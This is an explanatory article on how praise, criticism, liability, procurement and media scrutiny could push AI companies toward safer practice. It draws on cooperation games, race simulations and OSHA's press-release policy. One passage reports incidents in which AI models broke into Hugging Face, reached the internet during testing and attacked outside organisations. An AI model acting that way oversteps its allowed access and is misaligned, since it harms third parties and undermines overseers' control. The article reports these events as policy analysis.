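# Reputational and economic incentives for AI safety: what praise, criticism, liability and rewards do to company behaviour

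## Why AI companies may underinvest in safety, and which incentives could correct it

Reputational and economic incentives for AI safety are gains and losses that push companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) towards safer practice without a direct order. A company can lose by getting bad press after an accident or by having to pay for harm when a court finds it responsible. It can gain by winning a government contract open only to careful suppliers. The aim is to get companies to follow safety standards, which are stated practices for developing or releasing AI safely. These standards may come from a law, an industry body or the company itself.

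A reputational incentive is a gain or loss that a company expects because other people change their opinion of it and act on the change. Many people can think badly of a company but still buy from it, work for it and lend it money, in which case the company may improve the wording of its statements and otherwise carry on as before. The central question is therefore when these incentives change what AI companies do rather than only what they say.

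*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the standard account of why AI companies might need outside pressure to invest in safety. The three, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, argue that AI companies have the same reasons as other manufacturers to sell safe products, but that these reasons are weaker for AI companies and that competition weakens them further.

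### Why careful development may not pay

In an ordinary market, companies have some financial incentive to make their products safe. A manufacturer that sells cars without working brakes can expect to lose customers and face lawsuits. This incentive works if buyers can tell safe products from unsafe ones and if manufacturers face consequences for the harm their products cause. Both conditions are harder to meet with AI.

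Careful development costs money because companies must curate data, test their systems before and after release, and study how people might misuse them. It can also reduce performance, as when a developer caps the speed of a self-driving car, or revenue, as when it declines to build a lucrative kind of facial recognition. The biggest drawback may be delay. Months of extra testing could let a rival reach the market first, win customers who would later find it expensive to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers.

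Buyers can rarely judge how much safer extra testing has made a product. Airline passengers cannot inspect flight software, and users of large neural networks have the same problem. Even the developers find it hard to predict how such a network will fail, so an overconfident company may underspend on safety without meaning to. Buyers could wait to see which products cause accidents, which is tolerable for small failures but very bad for irreversible ones.

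Much of the damage may also be third-party harm, which falls on people who are not customers, staff or investors of the company that causes it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over faulty brakes, which endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. AI can separate customers from victims more sharply, as when a biased tool for predicting reoffending hurts defendants but the courts that buy it notice nothing. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are spread so thinly and have so many sources that no single company will have to pay for them. A catastrophe, on the other hand, could cause more damage than everything a company owns could cover. A company that could not pay the damages a court might order is called judgment-proof, and it has little financial reason to worry about the part it could never pay.

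Competition can also lead AI companies to underinvest in safety. If one company cuts back on testing to move faster, the others expect to fall behind, which gives each of them a reason to do the same. Drug makers also profit from being first, yet they do not keep cutting back on safety to beat each other. According to Askell and colleagues, the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures, which raises the minimum level of safety at which they compete.

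The argument assumes that being first is worth a good deal, which Askell and colleagues admit may be false. In many industries latecomers do better because they learn from the pioneer's mistakes and spend less on research. If this is also true of AI, companies are under less pressure to hurry and the case for outside incentives is weaker. Askell and colleagues present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios, not as a forecast.

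### The two-company game

They reduce the problem to a game between two companies. A company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, and defects if it lets that investment fall. (Cooperating companies go on competing in everything else.) Four letters stand for what a company expects to gain:

- *a* if both companies cooperate
- *b* if it cooperates and the other defects
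- *c* if it defects and the other cooperates
- *d* if both defect

The letter *p* is the probability, in the company's own estimate, that the other will cooperate. It is then rational to cooperate when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

The left side is the average payoff from being careful, weighted by how likely the rival is to be careful too. The right side is the same average for cutting corners.

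Take some invented numbers: a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 4. Both companies do best if both are careful, but a company that is careful alone gets nothing. If each thinks the other as likely as not to cooperate (p = 0.5), care is worth 5 and corner-cutting 6. Both cut corners, and each ends up with 4 when it could have had 10. A modest change in trust or in the payoffs reverses the choice:

| Situation | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Rational choice |
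|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, p = 0.5 | 5 | 6 | Defect |
| Trust rises to p = 0.8 | 8 | 7.2 | Cooperate |
| Reward of 2 for cooperating, p = 0.5 | 7 | 6 | Cooperate |
| Penalty of 2 for defecting, p = 0.5 | 5 | 4 | Cooperate |

Trust is enough here only because *c* is smaller than *a*, so a company that is sure its rival will cooperate does better by cooperating too. If *c* rises to 12, racing ahead of a careful rival brings the highest payoff, and no amount of trust is enough. Even at p = 1, defecting brings 12 and cooperating 10. Game theorists call the first version a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 2 or less for defecting achieves nothing. A penalty of 3 makes cooperation rational for any company that puts the chance of its rival cooperating above one half, so trust matters again. Public pledges and friendly meetings between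 laboratories may therefore help a great deal in a stag hunt but be useless in a prisoner's dilemma until somebody changes the payoffs. The penalty that counts is the expected one, so a fine of 3 that a regulator imposes in one case out of ten counts as 0.3.

Askell and colleagues use the inequality to identify five factors that favour cooperation. *High trust* means a larger *p*, and *shared upside* a larger *a*. *Low exposure* means that a company loses less by being careful alone, which raises *b*. *Low advantage* means that a company gains less by exploiting a careful rival, which lowers *c*. *Shared downside* means a worse result when everyone is careless, which lowers *d*. The plain-language summary, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives examples. Electronics makers that switched to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union had low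 exposure, since a rival that kept using lead did them no damage. A maker of USB connectors has low advantage, since plugs that departed from the standard would not fit other devices. The example of shared downside is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which the industry set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

That last case involves collective reputation, the shared standing of an industry, which one member's failure can damage for all. It is a less dependable incentive than it looks. If an accident at a careless company hurts its careful competitor just as badly, *b* falls along with *d*, and the careful company gains nothing from its care. Fear of shared damage therefore gives companies a reason to want rules for everyone, but much less reason to be the first to adopt safety measures.

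Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publicly gave similar reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped its safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the revised policy's argument that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In the terms of the game, Anthropic put *p* low and *b* very low. But a company that just wanted to drop a burdensome promise would have given the same explanation, so the explanation isn't evidence of which motive was at work.

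The game simplifies how companies behave. Real companies can cooperate to varying degrees and may defect without noticing. They also disagree about whether a given practice honours an agreement, which makes the agreement harder for rivals to enforce. But companies also interact repeatedly, and the threat of retaliation makes cooperation easier than it would be in a single round. Evolutionary models of AI races include this repeated play. If one advance could put a company years ahead of its rivals, however, the contest would look more like a single round. Askell and colleagues think that customers and courts, which respond only after the event, would then do little to encourage safety.

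### Four kinds of incentive

Among the remedies they propose is to add incentives to those that already exist, and they distinguish four kinds.

Social incentives consist of praise and criticism. Well-known researchers might publicly commend a company that delays a release to finish its tests, or condemn one that skips them. Critics can shame companies by publicising only the worst performers or specific violations. They can also publish a scorecard that grades several companies on the same safety criteria, which gives companies that do well a good grade to cite.

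Economic incentives change what a company earns. A government department could buy AI systems only from developers that allow outside testing. Philanthropists, consumers and other firms can attach similar conditions to their money.

Legal incentives penalize certain ways of developing AI. A law might, for instance, fine a company for releasing a model without a required safety report. A fine can deter both the company that pays it (specific deterrence) and other companies that want to avoid one (general deterrence). Liability for harm, which Askell and colleagues count among the existing incentives, comes in two main forms. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take due care, while under strict liability it pays regardless of how careful it was.

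Finally, some incentives are specific to AI, and one proposed example is early access to the latest generation of computing power. Safety work slows a company down, which makes defection tempting. First use of the newest chips is an unusual reward because it offsets that lost speed. The drawback is that it also accelerates the race for whichever company receives it.

Companies can also create incentives for each other through self-regulation, in which an industry sets and polices its own standards, as American chemical firms did with their Responsible Care programme.

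### The standards that exist in late 2026

Most leading developers have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic (2026) calls its framework voluntary, and companies can rewrite these policies quickly. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must now publish a framework and face fines if they break it, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028 Illinois will also require yearly outside audits, which check whether a company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

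The European Union's AI Act is binding, and regulators have been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the accompanying code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show compliance by other means. The United States has no equivalent federal statute. An order issued in June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

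### From conduct to consequence

An opinion about a company puts pressure on it only if three things happen in order. First, somebody observes what the company did and makes it public. Then an audience with power over the company acts: customers leave, engineers turn down job offers, investors ask for a higher return, insurers raise premiums, governments open inquiries, or rival firms conclude that their own restraint won't be reciprocated. Finally, the company has to expect these responses to continue unless it changes its conduct.

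A company may still avoid a penalty after a safety incident becomes public and regulators take notice. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the European Commission sent both companies requests for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A penalty remains uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests, so legal experts have questioned whether the law covers them.

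In these cases, the public learned of the incidents from the companies. This makes it harder to rely on reputation, since a company that discloses an incident invites an investigation it might have avoided by keeping quiet. Much of what matters for safety happens inside the lab before release, where no customer or journalist can see it. The new state laws apply mainly at this stage. SB 53, as METR describes it, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and protects employees who report violations.

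Publicity is no use if the audience cannot interpret it or cannot switch to another company. A customer who depends on one company's model may disapprove of the company's conduct but still renew the contract. Third parties who are harmed have no contract to cancel, and future generations cannot act at all.

Penalties may also be too small to change a company's behaviour. The main duties in SB 53 apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a single fine takes at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The European maximum, which Stanciuc reports as 3 per cent of yearly sales, would be at least $15 million for the same company. Even that may look like an ordinary expense compared with the value of a few months' lead, unless violations multiply or customers leave because of the fine. A company under pressure can also do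 the least that will satisfy its critics, which may be publishing a new document.

### What moves the companies

How much all this matters depends on what the companies want, and opinions differ on that. On one view, they maximise profit and value safety only for the money it earns or saves them. Even a company founded with other aims would have to behave this way to stay at the frontier. Frontier models need enormous computing power, and the investors and cloud companies that pay for it expect a return and can take their money to a less scrupulous competitor.

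Another view is that a company's investment in safety depends on the motives of the people inside it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. But they left values out of their analysis, partly because rising financial stakes may make the companies more profit-driven. They looked instead at regulation, at whether safety research makes products more useful, and at reputation, which they expect to help a company attract talented staff and customers.

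Their count of 80 safety papers, which the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024, fits neither view perfectly. The largest group, 31 papers, was about using human feedback better in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their owners. None covered the risks from AI systems interacting with one another. Those choices are roughly what you would expect from companies maximising profit. Yet 19 papers were about the internal mechanisms of neural networks, where the commercial payoff was much less obvious. The count omits research the companies kept private, so it is only suggestive.

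Askell and colleagues do not believe that companies care only about profit, but they mostly assume it as a worst case. They warn that treating companies this way can make the assumption come true. Good intentions would not remove the pressure to race, however, because a company that cares about the outcome and believes its rivals are reckless may hurry out of fear of what happens if they win. The two views of companies' motives predict different responses to criticism that costs no money. If only profit matters to companies, such criticism should change nothing but their press releases. If engineers and executives also care what their colleagues and the public think of them, it could change a decision about a release before any customers leave.

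## Formal models of when reward, punishment and publicity make safety pay

There is little data on how AI companies respond to incentives, so some researchers have built mathematical models. Most assume that a company does whatever is most profitable. The models can show what conditions would be needed for punishment, reward or publicity to change companies' behaviour, but not whether those conditions hold, because the modellers use illustrative numbers rather than measurements.

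The models below all use evolutionary game theory, in which behaviour spreads by copying and companies don't plan ahead. For example, a hundred companies might each have a fixed strategy, such as "always skip the safety tests", and compete in pairs for payoffs. Now and then one company compares its earnings with another's, and the more the other earns, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. Occasionally a company tries a new strategy at random. The modeller works out how common each strategy becomes in the long run.

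### A race between safe and unsafe teams

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) sets out the basic model. Two teams race towards a decisive advance in AI that takes *W* rounds of careful work, and the winner receives a prize, *B*. In each round, teams also earn a little and safe teams pay a little for precautions, but in a short race the prize is much larger than both amounts. A safe team moves at speed 1. A team that skips precautions moves at a higher speed, *s*, and always beats a safe one, but with probability *p_r* its shortcuts cause a disaster and it loses everything it has earned.

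A fast race ends sooner, so Han and colleagues compare earnings per round. Suppose unsafe teams move twice as fast as safe ones (s = 2), and the prize is worth 100 per round in a race at safe speed. Two safe teams expect 50 each. Two unsafe teams finish in half the time, so they expect 100 each, but only if they avoid disaster. An unsafe team racing a safe one expects 200 on the same condition, and the safe team gets almost nothing.

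| Risk of disaster | Each of two safe teams | Each of two unsafe teams | Unsafe team against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 70 | 140 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 10 | 20 |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if 50 > 100 × (1 − p_r), which means the risk p_r must be above 0.5. For any speed s, the condition is p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Safe play needs a much higher risk than this to spread by copying. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, a safe team earns 50 half the time and nothing the other half. An unsafe team earns 200 × (1 − p_r) half the time and 100 × (1 − p_r) the other half. Safe teams come out ahead only if 50 is more than 300 × (1 − p_r), which requires a risk above 0.83. The general condition is p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). (This is the comparison from the two-company cooperation game, with the chance of a careful rival set at one half.)

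The two thresholds divide the possible races into three zones. With s = 2, races with a risk above 0.83 are in what Han and colleagues call the compliance zone, where fear of its own disaster is enough to keep a team safe. Races with a risk below 0.5 are in the innovation zone, where teams earn more by skipping precautions, even after allowing for disasters. Races between the two thresholds are in the dilemma zone, where every team would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe teams earn more and the others copy them. At a risk of 0.6, for instance, each team ends up with 40 instead of the 50 it would get if all were safe.

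Whether trust could help depends on the level of risk. Up to a risk of 0.75, an unsafe team that meets a safe one earns more than 50, so it gains by exploiting its rival's caution and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.75 and 0.83 it earns less than 50, so two companies that trusted each other would have no reason to cheat. Even in that range, a population of teams that simply copy successful rivals still drifts into unsafe play.

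Retaliation does not promote safety in a short race. Han and colleagues added teams that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move, but this did not change the thresholds, because by the time these teams retaliate, the unsafe rival has a lead that it never loses. More competitors make the dilemma worse, because one team cutting corners can beat all the careful ones. With five teams and s = 2, their formula raises the top of the dilemma zone from 0.83 to about 0.96.

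### Slowing unsafe rivals and helping safe ones

The same four researchers then modelled teams that can change each other's speed, in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). Some safe teams are punishers, which slow down any rival they have seen acting unsafely. In practice, they might report the rival to the authorities or the media, or refuse to work with it. Other safe teams are rewarders, which speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the team that takes it.

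Punishment can work even if it hurts the punisher as much as the target. Suppose that when a punisher meets an unsafe team, the punishment brings both to a standstill and neither earns anything. At a risk of 0.6, the unsafe team would have earned 80 against an ordinary safe team. Two punishers who meet earn 50 each, while two unsafe teams earn 40 each. In an evenly split population, punishers therefore earn more on average and spread. The same holds throughout the dilemma zone.

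Milder punishment has less effect. If punishment reduces both teams' speed by 1, the punisher stops and the unsafe team continues at the safe speed. The unsafe team still wins, but takes about twice as many rounds. With W = 100, safety then spreads at a risk of about 0.75 instead of 0.83.

Rewards are harder to sustain. Rewarders can spread against unsafe teams when

p_r > 1 − (1 + help − cost)/(3s)

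where *help* is the speed that a rewarder gives its partner and *cost* is the speed it gives up. If the two are equal, nothing changes. If the help is 3 and the cost 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.58. But an ordinary safe team can accept the help and give none, so it always earns more than a rewarder. The population then goes round in a circle: ordinary safe teams displace the rewarders, unsafe teams displace the ordinary safe teams, and rewarders displace the unsafe ones. Han and colleagues found punishment at least as effective as reward in the dilemma zone, unless the reward was expensive to give and worth much more than it cost.

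Punishment can eliminate shortcuts even in the innovation zone, where they leave the teams better off. This happens when a punisher can cripple an unsafe rival while losing little itself, because it then wins the race at any level of risk. At a risk of 0.3, for example, teams get 50 each when they could have had 70. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards don't cause it, because at low risk the rewarders lose out to ordinary safe teams, which in turn lose out to unsafe ones. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that punishment is more effective when the risk is known to be high.

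This argument for rewards is weaker than it looks because it includes only the developers' earnings. Suppose a disaster also causes outsiders a loss of 150 in the same units. At a risk of 0.3, two unsafe teams together earn 140, but the expected loss to outsiders is 45. The net total is 95, compared with 100 for two safe teams. The punishment that looked like over-regulation would then be good policy.

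The model also assumes, optimistically, that only safe teams punish and that they punish only unsafe ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a real company may have worse reasons for slowing a competitor.

### Commitments that carry a penalty

One way to avoid over-regulation is to punish only companies that break a promise to be safe. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which teams can agree beforehand to take precautions. The agreement holds only if both sides accept it. A team that refuses can take risks without penalty, but if a team agrees and then cheats, the other team or an outside institution can slow it down.

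In simulations with s = 1.5, teams that openly refused to commit came to dominate when the risk was low, so there was no over-regulation. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, teams that committed, kept their word and punished cheats dominated. At still higher risks, most teams acted safely without any agreement.

In the dilemma zone, a team gains no advantage by refusing to commit, because committed teams take precautions only with partners that have also committed. They skip precautions against a team that refuses, so that team doesn't get to race a slower opponent. Most real pledges work differently. Anthropic's promise to pause under certain conditions did not depend on any rival making the same promise, and no partner or institution could slow Anthropic down for dropping it. California's SB 53 is a little closer to the model, but it fines companies for breaking their published frameworks,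 whereas the model's penalty slows teams down.

If punishment does little harm relative to what the punisher loses, some teams cheat by committing to precautions and then skipping them. Of the teams in these models, cheats most closely resemble companies that change only what they say. Han and colleagues suggest that partners could punish cheats by damaging their public reputation, but did not model how that would work.

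### Publicity and the choices of users

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models reputation as the incentive for safety, with no race between developers and no government. Developers make either safe or unsafe products, and users decide whether to adopt them. Some users always adopt, some never do, and others follow the media. Good media investigate and judge a developer correctly with probability *q*, but users have to pay to follow them. Bad media are free but no more accurate than a coin toss.

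Let *g* be what a developer gains when a user adopts its product, and *k* the extra cost of making the product safe. The developer's payoffs depend on whom it meets:

| Type of user | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns | Advantage of being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopts | −k | 0 | −k |
| Always adopts | g − k | g | −k |
| Follows bad media | 0.5g − k | 0.5g | −k |
| Follows good media | qg − k | (1 − q)g | (2q − 1)g − k |

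Only users who follow good media treat safe and unsafe developers differently. With everyone else, safety is a pure cost. If *x* is the share of users who follow good media, the average advantage of being safe is (2q − 1) × g × x − k. Safety therefore pays when

k < (2q − 1) × g × x

The factor 2q − 1 appears because errors hurt a careful developer in two ways. Some users turn away from its safe product, and some adopt a rival's unsafe one.

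In one set of simulations, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues set the gain from adoption at 0.4 and the cost of safety at 0.1. If good media are right 90 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.4 × x, or 0.32x, and safety pays once about 31 per cent of users follow them. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is 0.08x, which is less than 0.1 even if every user follows them. With these values, the media must be right more than 62.5 per cent of the time for this kind of publicity to make safety pay.

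The size of the audience is not fixed either, because users also copy strategies that earn higher payoffs. In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model, users gain 0.4 from a safe product, lose 0.8 from an unsafe one and lose 0.05 by following good media. With these values and q = 0.9, users do better to adopt every product without following good media once more than about 88 per cent of developers are safe. The audience for good media then shrinks, unsafe developers return, and users start following good media again. In the simulations, this cycle repeats indefinitely.

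Some populations never reach the cycle. If too few developers are safe at the start, users give up on the technology and no developer has a reason to be careful. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried 1,172,286 starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6 per cent of them ended this way. In simulations of smaller populations, where users and developers occasionally try a new strategy at random, the population could escape this state, so the collapse may be less permanent than the equations suggest. It still shows that good information alone isn't always enough to make developers careful.

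### Who pays for the information?

Good media in that model investigate whether or not it is worth their while. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, gave commentators incentives of their own. A commentator gains reputation by judging a developer correctly and loses it by judging wrongly. Investigating guarantees the right answer but costs money. A commentator who guesses will often be right by luck, so investigation is worth paying for only because of the times when the guess would have been wrong. It pays when

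cost of investigating < share of users who follow × chance that a guess is wrong × (reputation gained if right + reputation lost if wrong)

Suppose a guess is wrong half the time, and a commentator gains 1 in reputation for being right and loses 1 for being wrong. An investigation that costs 0.5 is then worthwhile only if more than half of users follow the commentator's advice. If the investigation costs 5, the reputational gain and loss must add up to more than 10, even if every user follows the advice.

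Factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when little reputation was at stake. When enough was at stake, commentators investigated developers, who then developed safely, and regulators stopped making an effort because there was little left for them to do. This saves regulatory effort but is fragile, because nobody would be checking developers if reporting declined. Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all the roles, and the models playing commentators also investigated when the reputational gain was high. This adds little evidence, because the prompts stated the payoff for every combination of choices.

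These commentators earn as much credit for correctly clearing a safe developer as for exposing an unsafe one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how rewarding only exposure can fail. It models a proposal in which governments require AI companies to hire private inspectors. A good inspector catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies but spends 1 unit more than a poor one, which catches none. Companies know which kind of inspector they face before they decide how careful to be.

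Paying inspectors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch discourages good inspection, even though the government pays only for results. Companies that face a good inspector behave safely, so the inspector catches nobody and gets a payoff of −1, while a poor inspector gets 0. Inspectors learn not to inspect well, and companies go back to behaving unsafely. A larger bounty would not help, because a good inspector would still have no violations to report.

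Bova and colleagues propose paying every inspector a fee and taking it back from any that let an unsafe company through. With a fee of 1.2, the good inspector ends up with 0.2 and the poor one, which has to return its fee, with nothing, so being good is now more profitable. The scheme works only if the government has the expertise to find out what the inspectors missed.

They warn that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if inspectors win trust and future work mainly by reporting violations. The same may be true of journalists and scorecard publishers. If their audiences notice only scandals, they will gain nothing from carefully checking companies that turn out to be safe.

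### Where the assumptions fail

All these models give a developer two options, safe or unsafe, but a real company can test thoroughly for one danger and not at all for another, or spend its safety budget where outsiders are most likely to look. In the media model, developers cannot change *q*, so a company cannot improve its reputation without becoming safer. Real companies employ people to improve their reputations by other means. If this work lowers *q*, it also lowers the maximum cost at which publicity makes safety worthwhile.

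The assumption that companies learn by imitation fits badly too. The race simulations use populations of a hundred teams, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, and they can plan. Bova and colleagues accept that large companies may be more forward-looking and less inclined to copy their peers. This matters more for some results than for others. In the race with s = 2, planning does not help when the risk is between 0.5 and 0.75, because cutting corners is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 0.75 and 0.83 it might help, because companies that could talk and verify each other's conduct would have good reason to stay safe. The failure of bounties does not depend on imitation, since Bova and colleagues get the same result when they assume that inspectors foresee how companies will react.

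Companies that plan ahead could be less willing to punish their rivals. A company may prefer to let a competitor take on the burden of reporting an unsafe developer. In an industry of three or four companies, it may also expect the developer it reports to retaliate.

Punishment in the race model also takes time, because a punisher sees what its rival did in one round and slows it in the next. If a single advance decides the contest, the penalty comes too late. If the prize is very distant, ordinary income matters more than speed. Han and colleagues found that safe teams then do well without help, and that teams can even take fewer risks than would maximise their joint earnings. The case for intervention therefore depends partly on whether companies believe that a decisive lead is close, which is hard to observe from outside.

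For catastrophic risk, the most important assumption is who bears the harm. In the basic race model, the unsafe team loses only its own earnings in a disaster. Han and colleagues also tried letting the disaster destroy some or all of a safe rival's earnings, but this made little difference in a short race because the safe team had almost no earnings to lose. They did not include harm to people outside the race. A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe therefore falls in the innovation zone as soon as cutting corners makes a team a little over 5 per cent faster. Developers acting on their own payoffs would accept that risk, however many outsiders it endangered. Bova and colleagues point out that voluntary agreements between developers would not correct this, because such agreements ignore harm to anyone else.

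The media model also assumes that users are the victims, a limit that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge. If an unsafe product serves its user just as well as a safe one and harms only strangers, following good media costs the user money and sometimes steers them away from a useful product. Self-interested users would stop following it, *x* would fall to zero, and safety would not pay however accurate the reporting was. Publicity would then work only if users cared about strangers or the information reached somebody else with power over the company, such as its staff, a government buyer or a court.

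## Natural experiments with publicity: workplace safety, restaurant grades and other disclosure rules

Formal models can show when publicity would make safety profitable. To learn whether it has done so in practice, researchers look for natural experiments, in which policy or timing happens to expose some firms to publicity but not other, similar firms. The cases below come from outside AI, in factories, building sites, restaurants, hospitals and mines, where governments collect enough records to show whether conduct changed.

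### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law in more than half of the American states. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than one per cent of workplaces a year, so most employers have little reason to expect an inspection. In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in three of the ten regions). Only about one inspection in a hundred led to a penalty that large, and unlike a grading scheme, the policy gave no publicity to employers with good records.

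For example, an April 2009 press release in a region that already followed the rule announced that OSHA had fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275. The release suggested that the plant had not made safety part of its culture and listed faults such as missing guardrails. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

Johnson compared cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it, because OSHA publicised the worst employers and comparing them with all the others would be misleading. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, and the difference is partly luck, since some inspectors are tougher than others and no inspector checks every standard. OSHA never published the cutoff, so employers could not aim to stay below it. The general policy was less secret. Safety+Health's *Barab* reports a speech in which an OSHA official said the agency had lowered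 its threshold to shame more employers. But an employer who heard the speech would still have found it hard to keep a fine just below the cutoff.

The data support the comparison. Penalties did not bunch below the cutoff, and facilities on either side had similar histories of inspections and violations. In Johnson's 2017 draft, false cutoffs at other amounts had no effect. Before 2009, the $40,000 cutoff had an effect only in the two regions that already used it.

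For the main result, on general deterrence, Johnson looked at other facilities in the same sector within 5 kilometres, whose managers were the most likely to see the story in a local paper or trade magazine. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at the neighbours of facilities just above the cutoff than at the neighbours of those just below it, where the average was 2.3. Regional offices applied the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 24 percentage points. If releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.40 ÷ 0.24).

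The effect is smaller over a wider area, as figures from Johnson's online appendix show:

| Distance from the publicised facility | Fewer violations per inspection | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 37% |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 37% |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

These estimates are imprecise. At 5 kilometres, the data are consistent with about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations. In the draft, violations at facilities in other sectors did not change at any distance, which fits the idea that managers pay attention to news about their own trade.

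Accidents and complaints trigger many inspections, and this could distort the results. If a release made the most dangerous workplaces safer, they would have fewer accidents and might drop out of the inspection records. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis in the draft using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, and got almost the same result.

Employers corrected serious hazards as well as minor ones. Near facilities just above the cutoff, violations in the most hazardous category were 24 per cent lower, compared with 17 per cent for all violations. In the draft, groups of neighbouring facilities also had 0.13 fewer inspections triggered by a death or several hospitalisations, 47 per cent below the average for the comparison groups. The size of that effect isn't credible, because dividing 0.13 by the increased chance of a release, as for violations, would mean that each release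 prevented about half an accident in groups that averaged less than a third of one. The result is some evidence that injuries fell, but it doesn't show by how much.

The evidence that publicity deters the publicised facilities themselves (specific deterrence) is weaker. These facilities had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections, but when inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents are excluded, the estimate falls to 0.6 and could easily be due to chance.

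### How one press release came to equal 210 inspections

Johnson's best-known claim is that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does. In the 2017 draft, the number was 40 or more. The number rose because Johnson counted a different area; the estimated effect within 5 kilometres hardly changed between the two versions.

For the draft, he counted only facilities within 5 kilometres, where about 20 inspections took place in the period he studied. A release improved compliance there by two to three times as much as an inspection of each facility would have, and twice 20 is 40. A footnote warned that leaving out facilities farther away made this a substantial underestimate. Johnson explained the later figure to the trade magazine Safety+Health, in *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020). Within 31 miles (50 kilometres), OSHA carries out about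 311 inspections in three years, and a release reduces violations by 30 per cent. An inspection reduces later violations at the same facility by 48 per cent, according to earlier research. The ratio gives

311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 194

and the gap between 194 and 210 is presumably due to rounding.

The comparison slightly favours press releases because it counts only an inspection's effect on the inspected facility, though news of an inspection may also influence nearby facilities. OSHA also had to inspect a facility and impose a large fine before it could issue each of these releases. The figure of 210 therefore measures how much publicity can add to enforcement, and doesn't show that an agency could replace inspections with publicity.

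Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that he doubted a press release could have such a wide effect, because too many other things influence safety. Those other things should be much the same on both sides of the cutoff, so comparing the two sides answers most of this objection. Foulke also expected any effect to fade, but in Johnson's data it was about as large in the third year as in the first. His complaint about the choice of targets is harder to answer, because an employer with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 penalty would get no press release. The policy therefore gave employers no reason to fear publicity for many small violations. The Trump administration later ended the policy.

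### Why neighbouring employers responded

Johnson thinks employers responded to the publicity because they feared how their own workers would react. A worker who reads about dangerous conditions at another plant may demand better protection, ask for higher pay or leave. These threats carry more weight where workers have bargaining power, so he compared areas with strong and weak unions.

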